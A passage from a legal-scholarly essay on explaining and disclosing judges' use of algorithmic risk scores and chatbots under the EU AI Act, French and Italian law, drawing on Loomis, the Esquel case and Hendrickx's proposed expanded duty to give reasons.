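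Article 86 could do more for the parties because it isn't limited to decisions based "solely" on a system's output. A judge who treats a score as one factor among several still relies partly on that output, so the defendant can ask what part it played. The explanation might be that the system rated the risk as high but the judge gave the rating little weight because it was based on arrests from ten years ago. Neither *Loomis* nor the formal duty to give reasons entitles a defendant to such an explanation.

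The right is still narrow. People can use it only if they know that the court used a system and consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where EU law already provides a similar right. Hendrickx adds that it is unclear whether the explanation must cover the system's inner logic, and that members of the public who want to know how a court decides cannot use the right. Since it applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably be of little practical use before December 2027. It also relies on the judge's own account, which was already the weak point in *Loomis*.

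A judgment may fall under the disclosure duty in Article 50 as text that informs the public on a matter of public interest, since it shows how courts interpret the law. But the exception probably excuses nearly every judge who uses a chatbot, because the judge has final authority over the text and the court can answer for its publication. The exception requires review of the text, but what counts as review is unsettled, and Hendrickx asks whether correcting the spelling would be enough. If the review has to be genuine, the Esquel judge, who left the chatbot's own line in his judgment, would have had to disclose its use because he had evidently not read the text properly. Disclosure would then amount to admitting that he had not checked his own ruling, and a judge conscientious enough to admit this would have checked the ruling instead.

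### France's ban and the score left out of the file

France has had a stricter rule for courts since 1978. If a court decision involves assessing someone's behaviour, the current Article 47 of the French data protection law forbids basing it on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality.

For most other decisions, the same article forbids automated processing only as the *sole* basis, but for courts it omits that word, unlike the European rules. The natural reading is that a judge may not rely on a computed profile even alongside other grounds, although one could argue that "basis" means the main ground. The AI Act's ban on predicting crime, which has applied since February 2025, is weaker in this respect because it covers predictions made solely from a person's profile or personality traits.

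On the strict reading, Horne could not have told a French defendant that an assessment had identified him as a high risk. He would have had to remove the score and rely on the shooting, the criminal record and the failures under supervision. That would be an improvement, because the judgment would contain only facts that the defence can dispute. But the Wisconsin court knew that there was a score to argue about, while under the French rule a judge who has already seen the score can comply by leaving it out, which removes the only trace of its influence.

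The ban therefore works best if the score never enters the file. Article 220 of the Italian code of criminal procedure, which De Robbio cites, excludes expert opinions on a defendant's character or tendency to commit crimes, apart from illness, because that assessment belongs to the judge. A defence lawyer could argue that a risk score is such an opinion in numerical form and should be kept out. The rule makes an exception for decisions about how a sentence is carried out, so it would not stop a tool like RisCanvi from informing parole. Excluding scores would also disadvantage defendants whom a score would have helped, as low scores sometimes did in Virginia.

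Another French law makes compliance harder to check. Since 2019 it has been an offence to reuse judges' names from published rulings to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they decide. The law was meant to protect judges from commercial profiling, but it also prevents researchers and defence lawyers from using those names to work out how often a particular judge agrees with a recommendation, which is the kind of record required for an argument based on *SCHUFA*.

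### Hendrickx's longer duty to give reasons

Hendrickx concludes that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act adequately protects the duty to give reasons, and examines whether the duty should expand. Judges who use an algorithmic evaluation would then have to account for the software by giving what she calls pragmatic and technical reasons, but they would not have to disclose their true motives.

The pragmatic reasons describe how the judge used it. Drawing mainly on UNESCO's guidelines for courts, she would have judges disclose:

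- which system and version they used, why they chose it, and what errors or biases it is known to have
- at what stage they used it, from first reading the case to editing the judgment
- whether the output served as background, entered the reasoning in part, or was copied word for word
- whether it changed their initial assessment of the case
- how they checked it, and whether they had training in such tools
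- for generative AI, the prompts they typed and the passages it wrote

The technical reasons would explain how the system works. Every judgment would at least describe the system in general, including its design and training data, and where necessary would also explain why the inputs in that case led to the output.

If the list had applied in Esquel, the appeal judges would have had most of the information they wanted. The trial judge would have had to identify the chatbot, print his instructions to it, mark point IV as its text, and state whether he had already worked out why the footage was valid. In *Loomis*, Horne would have had to write at sentencing whether the score had changed his view. Instead, he told a later hearing that it had not.

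That item is the most valuable on the list and the hardest to verify, since a judge may not notice the effect of anchoring. Hendrickx raises a related doubt about making judges state what they would have decided without the system. Such statements are hard to produce, and research suggests that thinking through counterfactuals does not significantly change people's choices. Judge Babler, who shortened Paul Zilly's sentence, is an exception.

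She also acknowledges the burden. Judges seldom have technical training, and the AI literacy required by the AI Act will not give them an engineer's knowledge. Disclosure also takes time. In Shenzhen, where judges averaged 744 cases in 2025, spending 15 minutes per case on disclosure would take 186 hours a year, or about 23 eight-hour days. Describing the software could take up much of the time it saves. No one could complete the list in a five-minute bail hearing.

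Longer reasons may also be worse. Hendrickx cites evidence that too much detail leads readers to confuse what matters with what doesn't, or to stop reading. Techniques for explaining complex models only approximate what the model did, and the approximations may not be consistent from case to case. Explanations may not even reduce over-reliance, because on a difficult task people sometimes find it easier to trust the system than to work through its explanation. Stricter reasoning duties in Brazil and Mexico have led to frequent appeals about the reasoning alone. A judge who has to justify a company's product also takes on responsibility that ought to stay with the company.

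Some of these objections apply much more strongly to the technical reasons. A general description of COMPAS would be the same in every Wisconsin judgment, so there is little sense in each judge writing one. The court administration could publish it once, with the company's answers and the results of independent tests, and judges could refer to it. Only the judge can connect the software to the case, by stating which output he saw, what he did with it, and why it suits or does not suit this person. Three sentences would often be enough, and they would be harder to copy from one judgment to the next than a standard warning. Hendrickx herself suspects that different kinds of software call for different duties, and leaves open whether a heavier duty is the right answer.

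She also discusses other scholars' proposal to make the process reviewable instead of asking for more explanation. The court would record how it chose the system, who configured it and how people used it in each case. Longo lists audit trails among the safeguards that researchers recommend for language models in law. Where deliberation is secret, as in Chubut, a legislature would have to decide who may open the records and when. But the records would not depend on the judge's memory or candour. They could show that a judge had opened the risk score before reading anything else in the file, or had signed a ten-page draft forty seconds after the software produced it.
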